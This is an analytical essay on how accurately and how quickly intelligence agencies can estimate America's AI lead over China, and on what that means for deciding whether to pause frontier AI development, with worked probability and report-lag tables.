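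In March 2026 U.S. intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" and repeated the 2030 goal, but they gave no figure for the gap. In the same document, they estimated that al-Qaeda had 15,000 to 28,000 members and that the number of missiles able to reach America would grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. So the agencies are willing to publish uncertain numbers. They may have a secret figure for AI, or they may not have agreed on one.

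The National Interest (2026) criticized the assessment for hedging on the most pressing threats, though its criticism concerned hacking, Taiwan and Europe, and it approved of the attention to AI. Hedging is defensible when evidence is poor, but a president who had read only the AI page wouldn't know whether China was two months or two years behind.

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a more urgent warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would transform hacking sooner than industry expected, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The heads of the alliance's cyber security agencies signed the statement, which told business leaders to install security updates faster and replace old systems. It named no country or company.

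The statement is also vague about what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took it to mean that anyone would soon be able to get hacking abilities like those of the leading American models. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 five weeks later. K3 was much worse at hacking than those models, so its release at most partly fulfilled that prediction. Still, the warning was early, and a company could act on it without knowing the exact date.

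Unnamed officials told Axios that week that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the alarm. Axios added that both countries had narrowed the gap faster than the agencies anticipated. This is the nearest thing to a public admission of error since DeepSeek, but nobody said what the agencies had anticipated, so their forecasts can't be scored. Axios' Japanese example, Fugu Ultra from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is poor evidence that Japan can train a frontier model itself, because Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models, including American ones.

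In the same article, President Trump said that "we're beating China by a lot". The agencies may not have told him otherwise, or they may have and he disagreed.

### How exact the number must be

Suppose an American company considers stopping work for four months while its Chinese rival carries on. If the rival needs six months to reach the American company's present level, the American company will still be ahead when it resumes, but if the rival needs only two, it will overtake the American company during the pause.

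Published estimates can't settle that choice. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated about eight. Even one tester's results can leave a wide range. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 70 narrow hacking tests, Britain's AI Security Institute placed V4 between two American models that were five and eight months older.

The closer an estimated lead is to four months, the more accurate the estimate must be to be useful. The table shows the chance that the true lead is under four months, if errors follow a bell curve and about two-thirds of them fall within the stated margin.

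| Best estimate of the lead | Margin of 1 month | Margin of 2 months | Margin of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| 6 months | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| 8 months | Under 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 12 months | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If a president thinks losing the lead would be five times as bad as the pause would be good, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%. The president should then pause if the estimated lead is six months, give or take two, but refuse if it is six months, give or take three. The agencies' standard phrases could hide that difference, because agencies call a 25% chance "unlikely". An analyst could correctly report that the lead was unlikely to be under four months, and the president might find that reassuring.

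Most published lags also measure past gaps, whereas the safety of a pause depends on how long the rival will need to catch up. The forecasts by scaling01 of when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview are therefore more relevant. A four-month pause that began when K3 came out, on 16 July 2026, would have ended on 16 November. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai both reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, after the pause, but their 90% ranges start during it, on 7 November for Moonshot and 24 October for Z.ai. American companies had probably trained stronger models by then, which would have given them some extra margin.

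### How quickly a report goes out of date

An exact estimate can still be useless if it is old. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes research 25 times faster at OpenBrain, the leader, and 10 times faster at DeepCent, its rival, in August 2027. A month-old report would therefore miss 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress at OpenBrain and 10 months at DeepCent.

Extra compute supplies about half of normal progress, and that half doesn't speed up, so Kokotajlo and colleagues count a tenfold speed-up in the other half as about fivefold overall. By the same method, a 25-fold speed-up becomes (25 + 1) / 2 = 13-fold overall. The table shows the progress missed as the number of months it would take at the ordinary pace.

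| Age of the report | OpenBrain, algorithms | DeepCent, algorithms | OpenBrain, overall | DeepCent, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 month | 25 | 10 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 75 | 30 | 39 | 16.5 |

In January 2025, the White House said publicly that it was looking into DeepSeek, 33 days after the company released V3. At the scenario's speeds, a similar delay would be long enough for more than two years of ordinary work on algorithms.

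A late report can also understate a growing lead. If OpenBrain's speed-up rose steadily from 10 in June to 25 in August, it did about 35 months' worth of algorithmic research in those two months. DeepCent, working at 10, would need three and a half months to match that. If both kept those speeds for another month, the gap would grow by 15 months' worth of research, and DeepCent would need five months to close it. A president relying on the older report would refuse a four-month pause that the lead could by then support. DeepCent would speed up as its models improved, so both estimates of its catch-up time are somewhat too long. But if DeepCent had stolen a model during that month, the older report would overstate the American lead.

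Real companies are far below these speeds. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a month-old report misses what used to be about two months of progress. An agency can tolerate that delay, but a yearly assessment would be too infrequent.

### Acting on a rough estimate

Still, leaders often act on rough estimates. The Five Eyes told companies to fix their security without saying which country would have dangerous models or when. A government can tighten security at American laboratories whether China is three months behind or nine.

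The belief that the gap is narrow may also matter more than its actual size. The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead gone and warned that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China accelerated. The British and American governments published their less flattering evaluation of K3's hacking about a week later. By then, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* had also pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. In the week before the evaluation came out, an official who wanted to block a safety rule could have cited the claim that America had lost its lead.

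JD Vance's answer about a pause fits this reply. He asked whether China would pause too, not how many months behind it was. A better estimate of the lag would do little to sway someone who thinks that way, but evidence that China had stopped or slowed might sway them. Company leaders have a similar worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who don't think they can safely slow down alone and are asking governments and rivals to restrain everyone.

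The reply is right about politics, but a government that paused because it wrongly believed it was six months ahead would still lose its lead. Rough estimates are good enough for decisions that make sense at almost any gap. They aren't good enough for a long pause if the gap is only a few months, as most recent estimates suggest.

A government could make the choice less delicate by pausing for one month at a time and resuming if the rival came close. Its estimates could then be less exact, but they would have to come faster and cover progress in models the rival hadn't released.

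### Who gains from a narrow gap

Many of the people who tell a government about the gap want something from that government. On the day Moonshot released K3, Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls and saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by copying its models. Anthropic had account records supporting part of this, but it would also benefit commercially if the controls slowed its competitors.

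Moonshot benefited from much the same story. It presented K3 as comparable to the best American models, as CFR notes, and after the model's success it told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. A Chinese company that wants investors and an American one that wants export controls can both benefit from the claim that the gap is narrow, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

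Officials can have reasons to describe the gap with a rival as narrow or wide. A narrow gap helps an agency ask for money, much as high estimates of the Soviet missile force helped the Air Force. A wide gap makes export controls look successful and lets a president claim to be winning. Former officials can speak more freely but don't necessarily have better information. In October Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser until January 2025, put the US lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). His figure was close to estimates that were already public.

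Some people think the public figures make China look closer to the United States than it is. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in July because they were unsure what the government would let them release. If so, an agency that compared only released models would overstate China's position.

Overestimating a rival's progress can lead a government to skip safety work, refuse a pause it could take without losing its lead, or sabotage a project that was no threat. The rival may respond by speeding up, which would make the original estimate look correct. Underestimating a rival's progress can lead to a pause that lets the rival take the lead, or to weak security around models worth stealing. Which mistake is worse depends on whether one fears losing control of AI more than losing the race.

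Underestimates are easier to discover than overestimates, however. A strong Chinese release will eventually show America that it has underestimated China, as R1 and K3 did, but if America overestimates a secret Chinese project and decides not to pause, it may never learn that it had time to pause.
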